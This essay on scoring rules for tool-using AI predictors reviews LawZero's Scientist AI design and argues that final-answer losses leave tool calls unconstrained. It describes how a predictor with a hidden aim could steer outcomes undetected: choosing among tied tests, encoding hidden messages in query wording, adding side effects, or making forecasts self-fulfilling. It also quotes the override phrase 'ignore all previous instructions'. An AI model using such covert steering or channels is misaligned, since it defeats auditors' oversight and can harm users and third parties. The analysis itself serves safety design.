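# Tool calls that a predictor's final-answer loss leaves unconstrained

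## How a predictor with tools is scored

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Weather forecasters were early users of such probabilities, and in 1950 Glenn Brier proposed a way to grade them, still standard today, that compares the stated probability with what happened. Many recent predictors are language models, and developers often let them search news archives or run code before they answer. This tends to improve their forecasts. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave research tools to 12 models, and the forecasts of all 12 improved. A predictor with tools takes many steps before it answers, but the usual training loss scores only the final answer.

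An invented case makes this concrete. On 8 February someone asks a predictor whether version 4.0 of a software package will ship by 1 March. The predictor can query the project's status database, which lists open bugs and past releases. It can query a mirror, which is a copy of that database on another server. It can run a simulation or ask another model. And since the project accepts contributions from outside, it can send the maintainers a fix for one of the open bugs. Each of these is a tool call: a step in which the predictor runs code, queries a database or calls another model before answering. (Sending the fix counts, because the predictor does it by running code.)

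Here is one complete run.

| Step | What the predictor does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries the status database for bugs that block the release of 4.0 | Two are open |
| 2 | Queries the status database for the project's past releases | 20 releases, 12 on time and 8 late. Three weeks before the due date, two or more blocking bugs were open in 3 of the 12 and in 7 of the 8 |
| 3 | Runs a simulation that draws 10,000 releases from this record and keeps those with two or more blocking bugs | 30% of the releases it kept shipped on time |
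| Answer | Reports a probability of 0.30 that version 4.0 ships by 1 March | |

Steps 1 to 3 are the transcript, the full record of the calls made and the replies received before the final answer.

The 0.30 is a posterior, meaning the probability of an answer given a prior and the evidence held. Someone who knew only that 12 of 20 releases had shipped on time would start from a prior of 0.60. Two open blocking bugs are much more common before late releases (7 in 8) than before punctual ones (3 in 12), so they pull the number down. Taking the project's past frequencies as probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

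$$\frac{0.60 \times 0.25}{0.60 \times 0.25 + 0.40 \times 0.875} = \frac{0.15}{0.50} = 0.30.$$

The posterior depends on the evidence as well as the question. A predictor that had the record of past releases but never looked up the open bugs would be right to report 0.60.

### The loss and its single minimum

Let $p$ be the reported probability that the package ships by 1 March, and let $y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. A final-answer loss is a training loss that depends only on $p$ and $y$. Two are in common use:

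- The Brier score is $(p-y)^2$. A report of 0.30 costs 0.49 if the package ships and 0.09 if it does not.
- The log score is $-\ln p$ if the package ships and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it does not. The same report costs about 1.20 or 0.36. The log score has no upper limit: a predictor that reports 0 for something that then happens suffers an infinite loss.

Developers do train predictors with tools this way. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a language model search the web and read pages for up to ten turns, then rewarded it with one minus the Brier score of the probability it submitted. Rewards usually include small additional terms. Their model received 0.55 if it submitted nothing, which is less than the 0.75 it would always receive for answering 0.5. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtract a small amount when a model calls a tool that does not exist.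 The rest of the reward depends only on the final number.

It is not obvious that grading a single number against a single outcome should teach a predictor to report its posterior. After all, nobody ever observes the "true" 0.30. The package ships or it doesn't. The Brier score works anyway, and the proof takes a few lines. Suppose the probability of shipping, given the evidence held, is $q$. Then the expected loss from reporting $p$ is

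$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \;=\; q - 2pq + p^2 \;=\; (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The second term, $q(1-q)$, does not contain $p$, so the report cannot change it. The first term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the expected loss has exactly one minimum, at the true probability. In the example, the lowest possible expected loss is $0.30 \times 0.70 = 0.21$, and a predictor that hedged by reporting 0.50 would have an expected loss of 0.25.

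A loss with this property is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest only when the reported probability equals the true one. The log score is also strictly proper. Its extra expected loss from a wrong report is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q$ and $p$, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, which is zero only when they are equal.

Many natural-looking scores fail the test. One example is the probability the predictor placed on the actual outcome. With $q = 0.30$, the expected score is $0.30p + 0.70(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 0$, so this rule would train the predictor to exaggerate. A rule that gives 1 when the answer rated more likely turns out right and 0 when it does not fails more subtly. An honest report of 0.30 scores 0.70 on average, and no report scores higher, but every other report below 0.5, such as 0.05, scores the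 same. The rule is proper because an honest report maximizes the expected score, but it is not strictly proper because other reports do equally well.

Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory for any number of possible answers. They write scores as rewards, so higher is better. An honest forecaster's expected reward can be plotted as a curve against the true probability $q$. For the Brier score the curve is $-q(1-q)$, a bowl with its bottom at one half. Reporting $p$ selects the straight line that touches the curve at $p$, and the forecaster's expected reward is the height of that line at the true $q$. If the curve is strictly convex, meaning it bends upward everywhere, each such line lies below it except at the point of contact, so any report other than $q$ has a lower expected reward. Gneiting and Raftery prove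 that, setting aside some irregular cases, a score is strictly proper if and only if its curve is strictly convex. The rule that only rewards picking the likelier answer has a curve made of two straight pieces, and many reports along each piece share the same line and therefore the same expected reward.

All strictly proper rules therefore have the same best report, but they penalize other reports by different amounts. Because real training stops short of the optimum, the choice of rule affects the trained model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares five proper scores as the reward for one language model, with the data and training budget held fixed. Training on the Brier score produced the best Brier score, while training on the log score produced the best log score and the smallest gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

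The proof only shows which report is best for given evidence. It treats $q$ as fixed, but $q$ depends on what the predictor has found. In the example, it was 0.60 before the predictor learned of the open bugs and 0.30 after. *AlphaBet* therefore distinguishes three quantities: the posterior given everything the predictor could have found by the forecast date, the posterior given what it did find, and the number it reported. Strict propriety makes it optimal to report the second quantity, but does not by itself require the second to match the first.

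### Why a single right answer matters for safety

Forecasters value strict propriety because only an honest report gets the best expected score. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of uniqueness to address their worry that AI systems will acquire aims that no designer gave them. They propose Scientist AI, which is built around a predictor instead of an agent. An agent, on their account, can choose among several actions and prefers some outcomes to others, and they try to remove both the choice and the preferences. They argue that each query has one correct probability, fixed by the predictor's prior and its data. At the optimum of the training objective, the predictor can output only that probability. Suppose a predictor somehow came to want the release delayed, and reporting 0.10 would help by discouraging the volunteers.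 It could not report 0.10 and stay at the optimum, because 0.10 is a worse answer than 0.30.

The proposed objectives measure how far a network's output is from the posterior, and they reach zero only when the two match. They are not Brier scores on observed events, but the safety argument still needs them to have a single minimum, which strict propriety provides in that simpler setting.

But if several answers were equally correct, the objective would score them equally, and something else would have to determine which one the predictor gave. Bengio and colleagues say that this would give a hidden agentic process "degrees of freedom" with which to influence the world. They discuss two ways such ties could arise.

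The first is a question whose conditions contradict each other, such as the probability that version 4.0 ships by 1 March, given that it shipped on 20 February and that nothing shipped in February. A conditional probability is the probability of the event and the condition together, divided by the probability of the condition. Both are zero here, so any answer satisfies the training objective. Bengio and colleagues would screen such questions out.

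A forecast can also change what it forecasts. Suppose the maintainers read the prediction. If it is 0.90, they work through the weekends and ship in nine cases out of ten. If it is 0.20, they lose interest and ship in two cases out of ten. Either forecast is correct once published. The remedy here is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, for example because someone deleted it at once. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), instead defines the predictor's target as a posterior computed from a fixed dataset. This posterior has a unique value whenever the condition has positive probability. If several forecasts would each be correct once published, the scaffold chooses among them. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the predictor that decides when to call it and what to release.

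At the exact optimum, uniqueness leaves no room for choice in the answer, but no trained network sits exactly there, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. By the algebra above, an error of size $e$ adds only $e^2$ to the expected Brier score. Shading a report from 0.30 to 0.35 therefore adds 0.0025 on average, while the loss on a single question for a report of 0.30 is either 0.09 or 0.49, depending on the outcome. It would take about 1,300 independent questions like this one for the average difference between the shaded and unshaded reports to reach two standard errors. So a small, consistent slant could survive a good deal of training. The 2026 paper also relies on more than uniqueness. It requires that training never reward a predictor for the consequences of its answers, and it argues separately that dangerous predictors are rare among those with any given loss.

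Even so, the claim about the optimum seems right within its limited scope, and it is attractive because it doesn't depend on inferring a network's intentions. If only one answer is best, a predictor that gives it has not used the answer to pursue anything else.

But this claim is only about the answer. It treats the predictor as a function from a query to a number, and the predictor in the table did three things before it produced a number. It could have read the open bugs from the mirror, received the same reply, and reported the same 0.30 for the same loss. It could have skipped the simulation and done the division directly. It could also have sent the maintainers a fix, which would have raised the odds of an on-time release, and then honestly reported the higher probability. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's research organisation LawZero, illustrates the danger of that last action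 with a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then makes the prediction accurate by throwing the game.

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design allows the predictor to deliberate at run time before it settles on a probability, and they warn that a system planning experiments might tamper with its own sources of information. Their uniqueness argument, however, covers only the final probability. If a single correct answer leaves a hidden aim no room in the answer, that still does not settle how much room the aim has in the earlier tool calls. Training can also affect those calls. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that reinforcement learning on whole runs may alter a model's intermediate actions along with its final output.

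## Which tool calls the final-answer loss fixes and which it leaves open

How far a hidden aim could shape the tool calls depends on how those calls affect the expected loss. If no call changes the event being predicted, the calls affect the loss only through the evidence the predictor has when it answers.

A tool policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the predictor picks its next call from the transcript so far. When the policy has run its course, the predictor holds some transcript $T$. Given that transcript the event has a posterior $q_T$, and the predictor reports a number $p_T$. For any one transcript the earlier algebra still applies, so the expected Brier loss is $q_T(1-q_T)$ plus $(p_T-q_T)^2$. Averaging over every transcript the policy might produce gives

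$$\mathbb{E}[(p_T-y)^2] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[q_T(1-q_T)] \;+\; \mathbb{E}[(p_T-q_T)^2].$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains after the predictor's last call. The second is a penalty for reporting anything other than the posterior. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove the same split for every proper loss in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026). For any such loss, the uncertainty term is the expected loss of someone who reports exactly what they believe (*Proper local scoring rules*, 2011). For the log score, this term is the entropy of the posterior, $-q_T\ln q_T-(1-q_T)\ln(1-q_T)$, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $q_T$ and $p_T$.

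The tool policy appears in neither term by itself. To see why, write the transcript as calls $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and replies $r_1,\dots,r_n$, and let $h_i$ be everything in the transcript before call $i$. The probability of the whole transcript, given the outcome, is

$$P(T\mid y)\;=\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid h_i)\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(r_i\mid h_i,a_i,y),$$

where $\pi$ is the tool policy. The predictor picks its calls from the transcript alone, so the $\pi$ factors are the same whether or not the event happens, and they cancel in Bayes' rule. Two very different policies that arrive at the same transcript therefore have the same posterior to report. What a policy changes is how often each transcript comes up. (An outcome-changing call, such as sending the maintainers a fix, breaks this argument, because it changes the probability of the event too.)

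So the expected loss of a predictor that reports its posterior depends on the tool policy only through the distribution of posteriors that the policy produces. In the release example, half of the 20 past releases had fewer than two blocking bugs, and nine of those ten shipped on time. Before the predictor looked up the open bugs, its posterior was therefore equally likely to end at 0.30 or 0.90, which average to the prior of 0.60. Posteriors always average to the prior, because the prior should already include any shift that is predictable before the evidence arrives. Economists often describe a source of information only by its distribution of posteriors, as *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) does.

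### A database, its mirror and an irrelevant script

Another example is a package with no past releases to learn from, so the predictor starts at 0.5. Before the release, a status database lists it as either "on schedule" or "behind". The listing is correct for 90% of punctual releases and 90% of late ones.

Without any tool calls, the best report is 0.5, for a log loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. If the predictor queries the database, its posterior becomes 0.9 or 0.1, each with probability one half. In either case, the expected log loss is the entropy of the posterior, $-0.9\ln 0.9-0.1\ln 0.1=0.325$. The same calculation gives the following expected losses for other policies.

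| Calls before answering | Possible posteriors | Expected log loss | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| The database | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| The mirror instead | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| The database, then the mirror | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| The database, then an irrelevant script | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| The database, then a separate source that is also 90% reliable | 0.988, 0.5 or 0.012 | 0.179 | 0.055 |

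The mirror adds no information for a predictor that has read the original. The separate source's errors are independent of the database's. It agrees with the database 82% of the time, which moves the posterior to 0.988 or 0.012, and disagrees the other 18%, which returns it to 0.5.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use the same probabilities in an example about calibration. A forecaster who never consults the database and always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because the event happens half the time, but has an expected Brier loss 0.16 higher than a forecaster who reads the listing. Adjusting the reported numbers cannot remove the difference, because it comes from evidence the first forecaster never collected.

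The loss thus influences tool use. In this example, it rewards a predictor for consulting the database and again for finding a second, independent source. But four of the six rows have the same loss, so it leaves the choice among them open.

### Calls that can come and go

A loss-neutral call is one that the predictor could add, drop or swap for another without changing the expected final-answer loss. There are several ways for a call to be neutral:

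- It can duplicate another, like the query to the mirror. Asking the same server twice has the same effect, as does putting the same question to it in other words.
- It can come earlier or later. If the predictor is going to read both the bug list and the release history anyway, and neither lookup affects the other, the order makes no difference to the posterior.
- It can come after the last useful call. Once nothing within reach would move its posterior, the predictor can stop, or it can make another thousand calls.
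- It can carry extra content. If a search request works equally well in eight different wordings, the choice of wording carries 3 bits, and twenty such requests carry 60 bits to whoever runs the server. A comment inside a program has room for far more.
- It can have side effects. A script may work out the right fraction and also copy a file or open an account. The loss stays the same as long as the side effect changes neither the event nor the evidence the predictor goes on to collect.

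Most of these cases follow an old rule in the philosophy of evidence, that irrelevant evidence can drop out of a probability because it leaves the probability unchanged (Schurz, 2025, *The requirement of total evidence*). But whether evidence is relevant depends on what the predictor already has. The mirror lowers the expected log loss by 0.368 for a predictor that has read nothing, and by zero for one that has read the database. Conversely, an encrypted file and its key may each be worthless alone but decisive together. Looking at each call separately is therefore not enough to sort neutral calls from useful ones.

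A final-answer loss assigns one number to the whole run, so anyone who wants to reward individual calls needs a separate rule for dividing credit when calls overlap or help only in combination. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule for a learning robot's observations, crediting each by how much it would improve a later decision. Credit for shared information goes to the earliest observation, and when two observations help only in combination, both receive credit. These conventions are sensible, but the paper reports no test of the method.

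Most loss-neutral calls are presumably harmless, and an engineer might object to them only because they waste time. But the harmful ones have the same expected loss as the harmless ones. For example, a request with a hidden message in its wording has the same expected loss as a plain request that gets the same reply, just as a call to the database has the same expected loss as a call to the mirror.

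### Free information never raises the expected loss

The table shows the loss falling, or at worst staying put, as the predictor makes more calls. This is a general fact, and for the Brier score it takes one line to prove. Let $q$ be the prior. Since the posteriors average to $q$,

$$\mathbb{E}[q_T(1-q_T)] \;=\; q(1-q)-\operatorname{Var}(q_T).$$

The expected uncertainty after the calls is the uncertainty before them minus the variance of the posterior. A variance cannot be negative, so a call that carries no penalty cannot raise the expected loss of a predictor that reports its posterior.

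Individual replies can still leave the predictor less certain. If it assigns a probability of 0.9 to an answer after reading the database, there is an 18% chance that the separate source will contradict the database. That would lower the probability to 0.5 and raise the predictor's Brier uncertainty from 0.09 to 0.25. In the other 82% of cases, its uncertainty drops to about 0.012. The average over both cases is 0.055.

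Other proper losses behave the same way because their uncertainty terms are all concave, meaning that uncertainty plotted against probability never bends upward. The average height of such a curve at several probabilities is at most its height at the average probability. In 1962 the statistician Morris DeGroot called any concave function of a probability an "uncertainty function". QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* shows that every experiment lowers the expected value of such a function or leaves it unchanged.

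The same result holds for decisions in general and is called Good's theorem, after a note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces similar earlier arguments to Leonard Savage in 1954, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. In the proof, an agent that decides without looking has to pick a single act to cover every possible result of the observation, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each result, even if that means picking the same act every time. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each state. It can always do at least as well as with a single national regime, because it can impose the same regime everywhere.

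Torsell adds that looking is strictly better unless the same act is best whatever the result. For a predictor, the act is the number it reports, and under a strictly proper rule different posteriors have different best reports. So any free call that could change the posterior lowers the expected loss, if only slightly.

With no limit on calls, a predictor at the optimum would therefore keep making calls until no available call could change its posterior. It would read the database or the mirror, then the separate source, then everything else that bears on the release date, including the maintainers' private messages if it could access them. In this case, the loss determines what the predictor ends up knowing about the event, but not how it finds out or what else it does along the way.

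According to Ahmed and Salow, Good's theorem requires that the observation be free, that it not affect the events on which the payoff depends, and that the agent update by Bayes' rule. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that the theorem's guarantee fails in games because extra information can lower expected utility when acts change the probabilities of states.

Ahmed and Salow also describe a stranger failure, in which looking makes a prediction worse. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions, and predicts whether the hand's position is even or odd. They can tell the position only to within one step either way. If the hand is at 53, they know only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so they favour "even" when the position is odd, and likewise "odd" when it is even. Looking therefore lowers the probability they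 give the true answer from 1/2 to 1/3, and raises their Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.44.

The example assumes that people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly which evidence they have received, a premise that philosophers dispute. A transcript normally avoids this problem because it contains the exact text of each reply. But a language model that loses track of a long reply may have a similar problem, and more tool calls could then make its forecast worse. This would increase the reporting penalty in the decomposition.

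### What a limit on calls changes

Real predictors have budgets, such as the ten turns that Afifi and colleagues allowed, so they have to choose among informative sources. Sometimes one source is better under any loss. For example, flipping the 90% reliable listing at random one time in eight produces a listing that is 80% reliable. Statisticians call the second listing a garbling of the first, because anyone who has the first can produce the second by adding noise.

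David Blackwell proved that one source is at least as good as another for every decision maker if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. Equivalently, the first source lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as the second for every uncertainty function. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extends his result to experiments with infinitely many outcomes. Pruss (2025) gives a version for forecasters, in which one experiment is at least as good as another under every proper score if and only if its posteriors are more spread out around the same mean, in the sense that the average of every convex function is at least as high.

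In many pairs of sources, neither passes this test against the other. Which one is better then depends on the loss, and under some losses the two are equally good even though they lead to quite different forecasts.

### Steering with honest answers

Suppose the predictor starts at 0.5 and may run only one test before it answers. Test A checks a listing that is 80% reliable. Test B checks whether a finished build of version 4.0 is already on the server. This is true before about 58% of on-time releases and about 3% of late ones, so finding a build is strong evidence that the release will be on time, while its absence is only weak evidence that the release will be late. The user is a company that will book an advertising campaign if the forecast is above 0.9.

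| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher posterior | 0.80, with chance 1/2 | 0.95, with chance 4/13 |
| Lower posterior | 0.20, with chance 1/2 | 0.30, with chance 9/13 |
| Expected Brier loss | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Expected log loss | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| Chance that the company books the campaign | 0 | 4/13, or about 31% |

A predictor with a hidden interest in the campaign could run Test B every time, and one with an interest in preventing it could run Test A every time. Either would report its exact posterior after every test, so its forecasts would be calibrated. No policy available to it would have a lower Brier loss. An auditor would find nothing wrong by comparing each answer with its transcript or the forecasts with the outcomes.

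The tie is specific to the Brier score, which depends only on the variance of the posteriors, and both tests have a variance of 0.09. The log score gives more credit to forecasts near 0 or 1, so Test B has the lower log loss. But the log score can also produce ties. If the lower posterior under Test B were about 0.316 instead of 0.30, with the chances adjusted to keep the average at 0.5, the log losses would be equal and Test A would have the lower Brier loss. Averaging the two scores produces another proper loss, which also has ties.

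By Pruss's criterion, two policies tie under every strictly proper score only if they produce the same distribution of posteriors. In that case the company would book its campaign equally often under both, though not necessarily on the same occasions. The database and the separate source each give a posterior of 0.9 half the time, but they disagree on 18% of releases, and for those the choice of source determines whether the forecast is high or low. A predictor that favoured high forecasts in general would gain nothing by choosing between them, but one that favoured them on particular occasions might, if it could tell where each source tends to err.

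Economists call the general phenomenon Bayesian persuasion. In the leading example of *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor faces a judge who believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor must by law report the full result of the investigation but chooses which investigation to run. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with one that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. An incriminating result then raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 0.5, just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants despite knowing how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the prosecutor can produce any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior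 by choosing a suitable investigation.

A predictor under a final-answer loss has much less freedom than this prosecutor. The persuasive investigation has an expected Brier loss of 0.15, since the posterior is 0.5 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, while the perfect investigation has zero loss. A prosecutor who minimized Brier loss and could run the perfect investigation would have to run it. So at the optimum, a predictor can steer in this way only by choosing among tests that tie for the lowest loss. Exact ties between tests as different as A and B require contrived numbers, but near ties are probably common for a predictor with dozens of sources to choose from, and picking the slightly worse source would raise its loss only slightly.

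The user is also not clearly worse off. By Good's theorem, a free test cannot lower the expected utility of a user who knows which test the predictor ran and updates correctly. Under the prosecutor's investigation, the judge gets 70% of verdicts right, the same share as by acquitting everyone. The company does better with Test B, which sometimes gives it a good reason to act, than with Test A, which never does. *Informational Substitutes* (2017) explains how the company can prefer one of two tests that tie under the Brier score, because each decision problem has its own convex curve of expected utility against the posterior, and the company's curve differs from the Brier score's. A predictor could therefore hurt the company by running Test A, in the sense of withholding a better test. Good's theorem does not protect third parties. In the courtroom example, the judge loses nothing, but three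 in seven innocent defendants go to prison.

### Computing and observing

The useful calls in the last few examples all brought in new evidence. The simulation in the first release example did not, because the bug list and the release history already determined the posterior. The simulation is still useful for a predictor that is bad at arithmetic, because it brings the predictor's report closer to that posterior.

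Calls that only compute therefore reduce the reporting penalty, while calls that observe reduce the remaining uncertainty. About half of the 10,000 simulated releases have two or more blocking bugs, so the estimate uses about 5,000 draws and adds only $0.21/5{,}000$, or about 0.00004, to the expected Brier loss. A predictor that skipped the simulation and guessed 0.40 would add 0.01.

Because of this distinction, the uniqueness argument applies much better to calls that only compute. In the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, the predictor approaches its fixed target with more computation, not with more data. They call a variable deducible from some evidence if the evidence gives it a probability of exactly 0 or 1. When a program's output is deducible, running the program cannot change the posterior, and any correct program leads to the same answer.

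A predictor could still try to cheat by repeating a computation and reporting the highest result. If it did this with ten small simulations, each with about 50 usable draws, it would overstate the probability by about 0.10 on average and add roughly 0.011 to its expected Brier loss. Reporting the mean of all ten would add only 0.0004. The loss therefore penalizes this kind of selection, whereas it is exactly the same for Test A and Test B. In a computing call, the loss leaves everything except the result unconstrained, including extra content and side effects.

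When tool calls make observations, each transcript has its own correct posterior. A predictor asked about the same release might correctly answer 0.95, 0.80, 0.30 or 0.20, depending on which test it ran and the result. In Bengio and colleagues' design, observations made after deployment can enter only a later, larger dataset. If a transcript reaches their predictor as part of the query, that query again has a single right answer. But having one right answer for each transcript does not determine which transcript the predictor will have.

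The boundary between the two kinds of call is not always sharp. Asking another model is computing if that model has the same evidence and reasons better, but observing if it has read something the predictor has not. A database lookup can also count as computing if the entire database is treated as evidence the predictor already holds. There is then a unique target, the posterior given everything in the database. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado's decomposition covers this case by splitting the loss into three parts: the reporting penalty, the average distance between the predictor's posterior and the posterior given the full evidence, and the uncertainty that remains even with the full evidence.

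Tests A and B still tie when counted this way. If they err independently, running both would lower the expected Brier loss to about 0.112. Running either test alone leaves the loss about 0.048 above that, so the two tests are equally far from the unique target. A predictor with two calls would do best to run both tests, but with one call, the final-answer loss doesn't determine which to run.

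## The view that tools should sit outside the predictor

If the loss can't determine which tool calls a predictor makes, a designer can move those calls outside the predictor. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, proposes this in its Scientist AI design. According to its release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a learned predictor only answers questions, and separate code that people can audit does any searching or tool use. The release announced LawZero's formal safety case, the 2026 paper in which the predictor's target is a posterior computed from a fixed dataset.

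In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as resting on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. LawZero wants a system with high intelligence but few affordances and little goal-directedness. Moving the tools outside the predictor serves this aim by taking affordances away from the component whose workings are hardest to inspect.

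### Who does what

| Part | What it does | What governs it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Takes a query and returns a probability | A training objective with a single minimum, at the posterior |
| Explainer | Proposes unobserved statements that bear on the query | Its own training, and the predictor's judgement of each statement |
| Scaffold | Calls the predictor and other tools, and decides what to release | Explicit criteria that people audit |
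| Guardrail | Estimates the risk of releasing an answer | A threshold that the designers choose |

The predictor is stateless, meaning that its answer depends only on the current query. When a probability is hard to estimate in one step, a second learned model, the Explainer, suggests a few statements that might help, such as "someone has already written a fix". LawZero calls these latent statements because nobody has observed whether they are true. The predictor judges how likely each one is, and the system averages the predictor's answers over the possibilities.

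In the release example, the scaffold would query the status database on 8 February and add to the question a record that the database listed two blocking bugs on that date. The predictor would then return 0.30. No network would choose a tool call. A line in a configuration file would determine whether the scaffold reads the database or its mirror, and an auditor could check that line.

LawZero's training data separate established facts from claims somebody made, and new documents must be sorted the same way before the predictor sees them. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the predictor receives the fact that someone wrote those words. LawZero expects this to weaken this familiar attack.

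The safety case sets three conditions on tool use. A call must reduce the predictor's error on the current query, the predictor must use the reply only as information to condition on, and the call must not train the predictor to steer the world through its calls. A strict reading of the first condition allows only calls that compute, since a call that gathers new information changes the correct answer. But LawZero explicitly allows searches and database lookups, so it presumably intends a looser reading.

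Before the scaffold releases an answer $q$, the Guardrail compares two futures. For a harm $H$ that the designers have specified and a context $c$, it computes

$$\Delta=\Big[\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\operatorname{do}(\text{release } q))-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid c,\operatorname{do}(\text{release nothing}))\Big]_+.$$

$Q$ is the predictor's estimate, and the logit of a probability $p$ is its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. The "do" marks an intervention, so the predictor estimates what would follow if the scaffold made that choice. If $\Delta$ reaches the threshold, the scaffold returns "noprediction". In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% probability that they would, but the Guardrail estimates a 30% chance that reporting this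 would lead to a designated harm, so the user doesn't receive the estimate.

The scaffold still has to choose when more than one forecast would come true once published, like the 0.90 and the 0.20 for the release date. LawZero lets it prefer the forecast with the lower estimated risk of harm, as long as the criterion is explicit and audited. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, would remove the choice. He argues that a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking among self-consistent answers, and proposes reporting a set of probabilities that a fixed mathematical rule determines. Suppose the package would ship with probability 0.60 without a forecast, but publishing 0.60 would encourage the maintainers, as would each revised forecast, until the figure settled at 0.90. The interval version of his rule would give the answer "between 0.60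 and 0.90".

This worry is weaker when ordinary code applies the rule, since code doesn't learn to get around it. But LawZero's criterion depends on the predictor's estimates of harm, so biased estimates could still influence which forecast comes out.

### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's main safeguard for the predictor itself is a rule it calls consequence invariance, under which no training signal may reward, penalise or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results. It also excludes choosing the saved version of a network that had the smallest errors after deployment, because a version could achieve small errors by making the world easier to predict. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) adds that training must exclude anticipated effects as well as actual ones, so that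 a predictor gains nothing by working out how a biased forecast would reduce its later errors.

The predictor can still forecast consequences. If someone asks what the maintainers would do after reading a forecast of 0.90, it should answer accurately. But training never favours it for causing one result rather than another.

The safety case also has a formal version of the condition, based on symmetry. In one example, a number starts at 0 and moves one step up or down at each moment, and the published forecast influences the direction. If the predictor gives an upward step any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, that becomes the step's actual probability. The predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 while making only correct forecasts, by giving an upward step a probability of 3/4 whenever the number was below 10 and 1/4 whenever it was above.

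A consequence-invariant predictor could not herd towards +10. It has to treat up and down alike, so its pull at +5 must be the opposite of its pull at −5, whereas herding towards +10 requires an upward pull at both. Herding towards 0 does meet the condition, and LawZero acknowledges that the condition gives no protection against herding towards a target that the symmetry leaves in place. LawZero also requires only the training process to meet the condition, and individual predictors will break it whenever their errors are lopsided.

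### The bound on dangerous predictors

At the exact posterior the guarded system is safe if the Guardrail is adequate when its probabilities are exact, which LawZero assumes. Theorem 5.26, the central result of the safety case, is about the imperfect predictors that appear along the way:

$$\nu_t\{Q : Q \text{ is dangerous}\}\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $\nu_t$ is the distribution of the predictor after $t$ training steps, where the predictor is random because its starting weights and the order of its data are random. A predictor is dangerous if releasing its Guardrail-filtered answers, rather than releasing nothing, raises the log-odds of the designated harm by more than a set limit.

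Suppose we sort randomly initialised predictors into narrow bands by their loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training multiplies the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band before training, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 100, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most 1 in 10,000. This bound holds because the overall chance is a weighted average of the chances within the bands, none of which exceeds $C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$.

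So the theorem is only as strong as the argument that both factors are small. For $R_{\text{shell}}$, LawZero argues that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio compares this to the board game Go. If about one move in 100 is good enough against a decent opponent and a game needs about 100 such moves, random play wins with a probability of about $10^{-200}$. The safety case gives a similar example of a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require the Guardrail to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction $0.01^{10{,}000}=10^{-20{,}000}$ of predictors would make them all.

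LawZero presents that number only as an illustration and rightly doesn't assume that errors are independent. Neural networks generalise, so a network that misses the danger in one manipulative conversation will probably miss it in thousands of similar ones, and 10,000 errors may have a single cause. The dangerous fraction could still be tiny, but the exponent is a poor guide to its size.

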